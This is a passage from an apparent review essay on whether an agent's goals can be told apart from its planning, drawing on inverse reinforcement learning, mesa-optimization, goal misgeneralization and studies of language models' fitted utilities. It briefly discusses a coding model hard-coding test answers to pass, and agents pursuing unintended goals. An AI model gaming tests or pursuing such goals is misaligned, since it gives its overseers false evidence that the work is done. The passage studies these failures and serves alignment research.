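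A pair that captured a person's real values and biases would probably take more bits to describe than the degenerate pairs. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to give the size of this bias for each product and person. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. The policy doesn't settle those disagreements, so any particular answer adds information to it. If the pair we would consider reasonable takes 1,050,000 bits, a preference for simplicity favours the degenerate pairs over it.

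Simplicity also has trouble telling a reward function from its opposite. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The pair (−p, −R) therefore fits whenever (p, R) does, and takes only a few extra symbols to write. It describes someone who wants the opposite of what we thought and fails to get it in a way that produces the same behaviour, like the hill descender with B.

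These claims differ in how firmly Armstrong and Mindermann establish them:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits every policy | theorem |
| The degenerate pairs fit π, and (−p, −R) fits whenever (p, R) does | theorem |
| Any helper's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum | theorem, from earlier work |
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit | theorem, but only for a "reasonable" programming language |
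| (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R) | theorem, with the same condition |
| Pairs that match human judgement are more complex | conjecture, with informal arguments |

The condition about language matters because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair is the single symbol "0" and all other pairs are extremely long. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but Armstrong and Mindermann exclude languages like this one by requiring that operations like applying a planner or negating a pair add no more than c bits, where c seems "intuitively low enough".

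Simplicity can still matter even when c is low. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, as in AIXI's prior, a ten-bit difference makes one pair 1,024 times as likely as the other. So a simplicity prior could strongly favour R over −R, or −R over R, because of a small difference in how a language expresses maximising and minimising. That difference would be an accident of notation, so it would be a poor reason to conclude that someone wants to be happy rather than miserable.

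Other measures of simplicity don't remove the problem. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, because it runs as fast as the policy. Penalising only the reward function's complexity favours a reward function that is always zero, and penalising only the planner's complexity favours the greedy planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but a mixture could still pass, such as one that treats a person as indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

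### Noisy choices

In practice, researchers usually avoid the problem by choosing a planner in advance. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from behaviour, and its algorithms need a "behavioural model" of how the two are related. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that some algorithms assume perfectly optimal behaviour. Because people make mistakes, many others assume Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are more likely but no action is certain:

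P(a) = exp(β Q(a)) / Σ exp(β Q(b))

Here Q(a) is the expected total reward if the person takes action a and then acts optimally, the sum runs over all available actions b, and β is the person's sensitivity to differences in reward. When β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows their choices approach those of a maximiser.

Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee on 88 per cent of mornings. If coffee has utility 0 and tea has utility 1, a sensitivity β of 2 explains this, since e²/(e² + 1) is about 0.88. Utilities of 0 and 2 with a sensitivity of 1 explain it equally well, because only the product of sensitivity and utility affects the choice. So do a utility of −1 for tea and a sensitivity of −2. This is the pair (−p, −R) again, in which the person prefers coffee but tends to choose what they like less. Researchers exclude this case by assuming that β is positive, because no record of choices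 could rule it out.

The trade-off between positive sensitivities and utilities is harmless on its own, because doubling every utility doesn't change what someone values. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate note that an observer who assumes the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly. But the trade-off matters if sensitivity varies. Suppose the tea drinker also chooses jam over honey on 73 per cent of mornings, so that sensitivity times the difference in utility is 1, compared with 2 for the drink. If their sensitivity is the same in both cases, they care twice as much about the drink as about the spread. If they choose the spread in a hurry, with half the sensitivity, they care equally about both. The same difficulty arises in comparing how strongly two people prefer something. Recent work still tends to assume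 that sensitivity is known. For example, *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the noise level as given and leaves estimating it to future research.

The formula also doesn't determine whether the noise belongs to the optimizer or the utility function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares inverse reinforcement learning with a branch of economics that developed the same formula independently. Economists usually assume that each option has a random extra value on each occasion, known to the person but not the observer, and that the person always picks the best option. On that view, the tea drinker wants coffee on 12 per cent of mornings. Other researchers treat the coffee choices as mistakes. Both accounts give the same probabilities for this choice, but on those mornings a helpful assistant would serve coffee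 under the first account and suggest tea under the second.

### Beliefs that offset utilities

In the two-part description, beliefs belong to the optimizer, and a change in the utility function can also offset a change in beliefs. Jessica Taylor shows this with a simple construction: if we double the relative probability of the possible worlds that have some feature and halve the utility of every outcome in those worlds, the agent's choices stay the same.

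In the umbrella example, the original walker gives rain a probability of 0.6. Doubling the weight of rain changes the weights of rain and dry weather from 0.6 and 0.4 to 1.2 and 0.4. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.6, gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

| | Original walker | Alternative walker |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Utility of umbrella in rain | 5 | 2.5 |
| Utility of umbrella in dry weather | 5 | 5 |
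| Utility of no umbrella in rain | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of no umbrella in dry weather | 10 | 10 |
| **Expected utility of taking the umbrella** | 5 | 3.125 |
| **Expected utility of leaving it** | 4 | 2.5 |

Both expected utilities on the right are 0.625 times those on the left. The same ratio would hold for a raincoat, a taxi or any other option. The two walkers therefore always make the same choice, even though one is more pessimistic about the weather and the other cares more about what happens in the rain.

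New evidence doesn't distinguish the two walkers. If a forecast raises the original walker's probability of rain to 0.9, it raises the alternative walker's to about 0.95, and for both of them taking the umbrella is then five times as good as leaving it. Bets on the weather don't distinguish them either if the alternative walker also values money half as much when it rains.

An observer can break the tie only by assuming something about one of the two parts:

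- **Utilities don't depend on the weather.** If carrying an umbrella while dry must be worth the same in rain as in sunshine, the alternative walker's utilities are inadmissible. This assumption fails for goods such as ice cream, whose value really does depend on the weather.
- **Beliefs are accurate.** Economists often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's probabilities match the true ones. If it rains on 60 per cent of such days, the walker's probability must be 0.6. This excludes all false beliefs, such as the imaginary wall between squares 3 and 4.
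- **The goal is already clear.** Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise. With some further assumptions, the researchers could then infer what servers believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances.

Richens and colleagues' method for extracting a world model from a policy also relies on knowing the agent's goals, which the observer chooses. When the observer knows neither the agent's goal nor its beliefs, behaviour leaves some uncertainty about both. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore treats an agent's world model as only partly identifiable, and examines which actions the agent might take in new situations given that uncertainty.

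### Watching the agent in other environments

Even if the observer is right about the agent's planner and beliefs, the agent's behaviour in one environment fits many reward functions. Suppose a noisy agent on the five squares can go left, go right or stay. Its policy has ten free numbers, because on each square two of the probabilities determine the third. A reward function with a value for each action on each square has 15. Five numbers, one for each square, therefore remain undetermined, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that more data from the same environment can't determine them.

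As an extreme case, Rawat and Rust note that if β is 1, setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability reproduces any policy exactly. This is a noisy version of the greedy pair, in which a person wants to do whatever they do.

The remaining freedom consists of bonuses and penalties that cancel out. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, a courier can drive from a depot to a customer directly or through a village, and a reward one step later counts for 0.9 times as much. Adding a bonus of 9 for taking the village road and a penalty of 10 for leaving the village one step later changes the route's value by 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so the courier's choices stay the same. If engineers then reroute the road around the village, a courier with the altered reward function would get the bonus without the penalty, and might switch to that road when a courier with the original function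 would not.

Skalse and Abate conclude that this ambiguity does no harm if the inferred reward function is used in the environment where it was learned, but that the function is not guaranteed to work elsewhere. The example also suggests that watching the same courier before and after the road changes could remedy this. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, if the agent's planner is known, observing the agent in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines its reward function up to a constant.

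Demonstrations can be hard to collect, so Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environments. Their algorithm first watches an expert in each available environment. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward function that are still uncertain. After n rounds, the loss from relying on the inferred reward falls roughly in proportion to 1/n. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with.

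The method assumes that the expert is optimal apart from a known level of noise, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the expert departs from that model, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is. Observing an agent in more environments can therefore reveal what it wants, given an assumption about how it plans, but can't confirm that assumption. A hill climber with A and a hill descender with B would behave identically on any row of squares, as long as each square's score under B was 10 minus its score under A.

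### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Assuming that people behave almost rationally can work very well in a narrow domain. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward model with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. The assumption is plausible here because travellers know roughly where they are going and have plenty of practice at getting there. There is less reason to trust it when people make choices about health, money or careers.

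An observer who assumes the wrong planner can mistake a limitation for a preference. *Human irrationality* (2021) includes a grid in which a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the two rewards are nearly equal. In the paper's simulations, the inferred rewards were much less accurate when the observer assumed the wrong planner than when the person was irrational in a way the observer knew about. Some known irrationalities even made the rewards easier to infer.

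Impatience causes a related problem. Many people would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow but would rather have £110 in 31 days than £100 in 30. This pattern fits hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls quickly over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that even if an observer knows exactly how such a person discounts, the person's behaviour can leave their reward function too ambiguous to determine what they would choose without this bias, using ordinary exponential discounting. The observer then can't work out the effect of keeping the person's values and changing only the optimizer, which separating the two was meant to make possible.

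Small errors can be as bad as large ones in the worst case. Suppose the courier's road bonus is 900 and the later penalty is 1,000. At a discount factor of 0.9 they cancel, but at 0.91 the village road loses 10 points. Scaling up the bonus and penalty widens this gap without limit. Skalse and Abate use this mechanism to prove that an observer who assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor can't guarantee a useful answer. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, where their rankings are opposite. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart, and the observer can't guarantee that the inferred reward function is any closer than that to the true one. The same is true of any error about how actions affect the environment.

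Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too construct cases in which a tiny error in the assumed planner leads to a huge error in the inferred reward, but they argue that these cases are contrived. They show that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, provided a further condition holds. Roughly, the condition is that making an option more rewarding never leads someone who already prefers it to switch to another. In their simulations, small errors in modelling natural biases such as short-sightedness mostly led to small errors in the inferred reward. The same was true of a bias they derived from real people playing a lunar-landing game.

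The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every reward function, including one that gives a courier a bonus of 900 for taking a road and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving the village. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the behaviour best, which removes much of the ambiguity before the analysis begins. Skalse and Abate object to that assumption, but accept that excluding strange reward functions might avoid some of their own negative results. It is difficult to exclude the strange functions without also excluding the true one. A better model of human planning will probably improve the inferred values in ordinary cases, but even an accurate model doesn't by itself guarantee that those values are right.

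One could also try to learn the planner instead of assuming it. Hong and colleagues report that Rohin Shah and others tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations on similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model on examples of behaviour paired with the correct reward function, so that it learns the link between the two directly. This requires no explicit theory of human irrationality, but somebody has to know the correct rewards for the training examples.

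### Adding assumptions about values

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing information "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people value or what counts as rational that can't be learned from observation alone. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, which is why they can often agree about what a stranger wants even though the theorem also applies to their inferences.

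Suppose an agent has utility function A or −A and either maximises or minimises it, with all four combinations equally likely. Identifying the combination requires two yes-or-no answers. Observing the agent's policy provides only one, because maximising A produces the same policy as minimising −A, and minimising A produces the same policy as maximising −A. The assumption that the agent tries to get what it wants provides the other.

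Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, make this point in general terms and conclude that a machine can't learn human values from unlabelled behaviour alone. It would also need assumptions, some so obvious that people rarely state them. One is that someone red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and not enjoying it. Other assumptions are more contentious, for example that moral values matter more than tastes, or that an idealised version of a person's preferences should leave out their unconscious prejudices. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list of these assumptions would be far too complex to write by hand.

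Gorman and Armstrong also simulate what can happen when a system doesn't separate values from weaknesses. A recommender picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Some features of a video appeal to the user's preferences, and others, such as cliff-hangers, exploit the user's irrationalities. When the system uses both kinds of feature and chooses videos only to keep people watching, users finish about 77 per cent of them. When it always picks the video the user would most enjoy, they finish 46 per cent. But if doing something else is worth 0 to the user, the first system's videos are worth about −2.4 on average and the second's about +3. An observer who took every finished video as a sign of preference would wrongly conclude that users prefer the first system's videos. These numbers depend on the simulation's setup, so they illustrate the error but don't measure how common it is.

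### Evidence from inside the agent

An observer who can see how an agent reaches its decisions has more evidence than the agent's policy alone provides. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is stronger. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

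Now suppose Alice is a program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above one half. The other estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who reads the code can see which version they have.

Reading it still requires some interpretation. The variable names may be misleading, since a programmer could have stored Bob's chance of winning under the name of Alice's. The sign can also be ambiguous. If a program computes a number for each action and picks the highest, we would naturally call that number its utility, but one could also call it a penalty that the program maximises. So internal evidence doesn't remove the need for normative assumptions, although modest ones may be enough. Such evidence is also much easier to get from a short program with labelled variables than from a human brain or a trained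 neural network, where an observer would first have to find out whether anything plays the role of a utility function.

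## Whether trained neural networks have two separate parts

Anyone who reads the code of Alice's poker program can find the line that specifies whose win counts, but nobody writes such a line for a neural network. Engineers write a training objective and an algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, often billions of numbers, until the network scores well on that objective. The trained network may contain something that works as a utility function and something that works as an optimizer, or it may be a collection of learned responses that doesn't divide that way.

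### The training algorithm and the network it produces

The training algorithm is always an optimizer, and the network it produces may be one too. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and its objective the base objective. If the trained network searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well, they call it a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" being the opposite of "meta"), and they call the objective it uses for scoring the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, while the mesa-objective is whatever objective the training algorithm happened to find that gave good results in training.

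Suppose an agent learns to find its way through mazes where every door is red, and the base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent that values doors and an agent that values red things would both score perfectly. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, they would walk to different places with equal skill.

Once training is over, the base objective no longer influences what the network does. This allows two kinds of mistake. The base objective can differ from what the programmers want, as it did when OpenAI's code flipped a sign, and the mesa-objective can differ from the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues call preventing the first mistake "outer alignment" and preventing the second "inner alignment".

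Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution, which selected human brains for passing on genes. People use those brains to pursue aims of their own, and some decide not to have children. Most plants, however, aren't trying to achieve anything and just respond in ways that evolution has favoured. A network that classifies images is usually more like a plant than a person, since training has optimised it but it doesn't optimise anything itself. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a network that does search will have a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

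### What reward does during training

In reinforcement learning the base objective is reward, so it is tempting to assume that the trained agent wants reward. The way training works gives little reason to think so. In the simplest policy-gradient method, an agent takes action a in situation s and gets reward R, and the training algorithm then changes the weights θ by

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

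Here ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that most increases the chance of that action, and α sets the step size. The reward also scales the change, but the network need not receive it as an input. If the maze agent walked to the door because it detected something red, the update makes it more inclined to walk towards red things. The update strengthens a desire for reward only if that desire already contributed to the choice.

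Every agent that reaches the red door gets the same reward, whether it wants doors, red things or the reward itself. So although training selects agents that get a lot of reward, the score alone doesn't favour agents that want it.

A network could still come to pursue reward. A language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have representations of reward that this training can strengthen. A network can also learn its own learning procedure, which might aim at reward even if the training rule is as simple as the one above. Cheating is ambiguous evidence that a model pursues reward, because a coding model that hard-codes a test's expected answers might be aiming for the reward or only for a passing test. To tell which, one would have to offer it a choice between passing without reward and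 getting reward without passing.

A similar puzzle arises when people use reinforcement learning to model natural agents. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on whatever serves as reward in humans. It should be simple enough to correspond to innate signals that update behaviour, but it should also be what an agent fundamentally values and tries to achieve. A sweet taste, for example, could train a child's habits, but it is a poor description of what an adult wants from life.

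### An agent that kept its skill and missed the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental examples of agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. The best-known of these agents plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

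They got similar results in three other games:

| Game | What earned reward | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | cheese, always in the top right corner | cheese in a random place | went to the top right corner |
| Maze with lines | a yellow line | a yellow gem and a red line | chose the gem 89 per cent of the time |
| Keys and chests | opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

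In each case the reward function was correct, but the training levels didn't distinguish the intended goal well enough from an easier one. When just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes an agent that learned to go for the coin through further training on the changed levels, even though it got no information about reward there.

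The CoinRun network has two components that look like an optimizer and its utility function. An "actor" chooses the moves, and a "critic" estimates how much reward to expect from each position, which guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues checked the critic's estimates on 950 images. The estimates were high near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then replaced the wall at the end with one the character could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor walked through the wall all 114 times it got there, so it wasn't maximising the critic's estimates. The actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to give high estimates near the wall, although the reward was for the coin.

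The experiment shows that a change of setting can affect skill and apparent goal separately, but not that the network stores them separately. A habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would produce the same behaviour without any search or representation of a goal, and Langosco and colleagues state that they haven't demonstrated a mesa-optimizer. They offer a formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed, which compares how well a set of possible goals and a set of fixed rules of behaviour predict an agent's path. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong place came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random. But the researchers made those paths by hand in a small grid, and the test is too slow for complex environments.

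### Utility functions fitted to language models' answers

Language models can answer questions about what they prefer, which gives researchers another way to look for a utility function. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. They repeated each question with the options in both orders, and then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, an outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

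P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the means differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the language model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models made choices that fitted this formula better, and they had fewer circular preferences. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 per cent.

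Other tests looked at how these utilities combine with beliefs. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results, even when the model had to work out the probabilities, as with the result of an election. Mazeika and colleagues also wrote 20 two-step scenarios, in which the starting situation changes the chance of a good or bad ending. Larger models tended to value the starting situations according to the endings they were likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, which suggests that the models were using what they know about the world.

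This is good evidence that many of a large model's answers fit one ranking, but weaker evidence that the model has a utility function that guides what it does. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but it may deny any such preference if asked directly, and the fitted utilities don't show which answer better represents its values. Averaging over the order of the options can also hide inconsistency, since a model that always picks option A will look indifferent between all of them.

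GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later fitted hyperbolic discounting. Under this pattern, preferences can reverse as a reward gets closer, so a single ranking of outcomes doesn't capture what the model will choose at different times.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict the utility of each outcome. In larger models the probes worked almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. But a probe can pick up information that the network doesn't use. In another experiment, they changed a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new questions. This shows that preferences can change, but not that the network stores them separately from everything else.

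### Separating effort from ability

If an agent fails at a task, it may lack the ability or it may not be pursuing the goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how far a goal helps to predict what an agent does. Their score compares two predictions of the agent's actions. One assumes that the agent is noisily pursuing utility function U, with the Boltzmann sensitivity β that fits best, and the other assumes that it acts at random:

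score = max over β of E[ log P(action | U, β) − log(1 / number of actions) ]

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and there is cheese on one side. The score is 0.69 if the mouse always goes to the cheese, 0.19 if it goes there 80 per cent of the time, and 0 if it chooses at random. Because β can vary, the mouse doesn't have to be perfect to count as goal-directed, but the score doesn't separate effort from ability. A hungry mouse with a poor sense of smell and a mouse with a good one but little interest in cheese could both get 0.19. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also gets 0.69, because the score doesn't distinguish maximising a utility function from minimising it.

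The score also depends on what the utility function can refer to. If the function can refer to the agent's own actions, every deterministic agent gets the maximum score, because it perfectly pursues the goal of doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of the evidence for a goal, and warn that a low score might only mean that the agent cares about something nobody thought to measure.

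Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove ability from the measurement. They first test a model on each part of a task separately and use the results to estimate how well it could do on the whole. They then calculate

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

For example, suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 17 cm, and its separate abilities should allow 18 cm, its score is 2/3. A clumsy model can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its abilities should allow.

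In the experiments, eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic worked with three to five simulated blocks. The models could measure each block's height any number of times, but every measurement had random error. All eight took fewer measurements when finding the heights was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at carrying out a building plan on its own, but did no better than the others when it also had to make the plan. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but not enough to bring it up to its full ability.

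The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable trait. The score still depends on how the researchers divide a task into steps. A model that can do every step but is bad at combining them will look unmotivated, though Everitt and colleagues found in the logs that the models nearly always had the right approach. The score also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short might measure each block only once because it is successfully pursuing that other goal. Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025, when some of the models were already a year old, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

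*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises behavioural measures, including MacDermott and colleagues' definition, as well as attempts to find goals inside a network. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The mouse and the blocks support the weaker claim that a score always depends on someone's choice of goal, variables and subtasks, but researchers who make the same choices should get the same score.

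### Wrong goals or inconsistent behaviour

A system with a capable optimizer and the wrong utility function should fail in the same direction again and again. If it isn't much of an optimizer, its failures should be scattered. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use this difference to split a model's errors into two terms:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ when it repeats the same task. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error, so a value of 1 would mean that all the error came from variance. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question every time, its error-incoherence is 0. If it spreads its answers evenly over all the options, its error-incoherence is one half by a squared-error measure, because its average answer is well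 short of the correct one.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. When the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half, the longer half was more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same. The pattern therefore isn't only because hard questions take longer.

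The effect of size was less consistent. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones coherence fell slightly or stayed the same. A larger model can be more incoherent by this measure and still be more reliable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a large one has 1 and 1.5. Error-incoherence rises from 40 to 60 per cent, while total error falls from 10 to 2.5.

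One experiment comes close to separating a network's optimizer from its goal. Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, then let each network continue from its own predictions. Larger networks had lower bias and variance, but bias fell much faster with size. In other words, as networks got larger, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving towards it consistently. However, the networks were copying an optimizer with a single correct goal, so the result doesn't show what happens when a network has to pick up its goal indirectly.

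Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their measurements don't fully support this, because neither bias nor variance corresponds neatly to a part of an agent. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a false belief, which belongs to its optimizer, but the error counts as bias. And if an agent picked a new goal at random for each attempt and pursued it very well, much of its error would count as variance. Hägele and colleagues also believe their tasks had well-specified objectives, and they expect bias to dominate if capable models train on wrong objectives, as in the overoptimization experiments, where the proxy reward diverged from the gold reward.

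Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. Averaging works for exam questions but not for most actions in the world, because an agent can't undo them and try again.

### Looking for a goal inside the network

To show that a network has a separate goal, researchers would ideally find where it represents the goal, change only that, and see the network plan just as well for the new goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) took some of these steps with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They gave it text maps of grids 7 to 15 squares wide and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time.

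The model's behaviour looked fairly goal-directed. It made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned during training that keys matter in games, and that the prompt didn't fully override this.

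They then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity before it began to reason. A small neural network correctly identified the contents of about 70 to 75 per cent of squares. On grids where it reached 76 per cent, a linear probe reached only 39, so the model doesn't seem to store the map in a simple form. The best guesses for the goal's position and the model's own were usually within two squares of the truth, but the walls were much less clear. After the model had reasoned, the map was harder to recover and the model's next move was easier to predict.

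The researchers used the reconstructed maps to test whether the model's bad moves were sensible responses to false beliefs. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that some were, but two of the four directions often lead towards a goal, so a fair number of moves would match by chance. The real grid also explained slightly more of the model's moves overall, about 87 per cent against 82.5 per cent. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred map to a single position each for the goal and the agent. When they allowed several candidate positions, the reconstructed maps did better than the real grid, but allowing more candidates also makes any given move more likely to count as right.

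In the most direct test, the researchers replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activity in all the layers at once, and only at the symbols for the grid or just before the model gave its move. Replacing activity in one layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The experiments didn't find a goal that can be changed in a single place, but they were preliminary, and a more precise method might still find one.

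Even a successful edit would need careful interpretation, because the probes find the goal square's location, which is part of the world model. The goal of reaching that square came from the prompt. Moving the square in the model's map would be like moving the cheese, and would leave the goal unchanged. Changing the goal would mean making the model avoid the square or head for the key, while leaving its map and its ability to find a route intact.

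### When a goal shapes what the agent notices

Researchers may fail to find separate parts in a trained network because the parts don't form separately. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) argues that an agent's description of the world and its sense of what is desirable both develop from its goals. Standard reinforcement learning starts with a set of states, such as positions on a chessboard, and then adds a reward function that scores them. The paper points out that people rarely get such a list in advance. Someone who wants to cross a busy road watches the crossing and the signal, while someone who wants a taxi looks for which cars are taxis and whether they are free.

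The idea comes partly from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we group things under a concept because they serve the same purpose. Formally, a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Distributions with equal rank form a single "telic state", from the Greek word for an end or purpose. For example, if there are six routes to a park and you only want to get there, all six belong to one state. If you also want coffee on the way, they divide into routes that pass the café and routes that don't. Changing the goal therefore changes the states, so one can't keep the agent's description of the world fixed and put in a new utility function.

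Some evidence from neuroscience fits this view. Cells in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, which researchers once thought provided a neutral map of space, also respond to where an animal's goals are. Amir and colleagues predict that the brain's map of a task will always be tied to activity related to preferences, and that the brain will represent different actions that serve the same goal more similarly at higher levels of processing. They also predict that agents with telic states will learn faster than standard methods on some tasks, such as visiting a series of places within time limits to earn a single reward at the end. These predictions would be weakened if the map stayed the same when an animal's goals changed, or if a standard learner did just as well on those tasks.

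Amir and colleagues' formal account keeps more of the division than it first seems to. It assumes that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, which predicts what it will observe after each action. The goal then determines which differences between experiences matter. On this reading, the world model still doesn't depend on the goal, and only the simplified description built on top of it changes with the goal. They present the framework as an extension of reinforcement learning rather than a rival to it.

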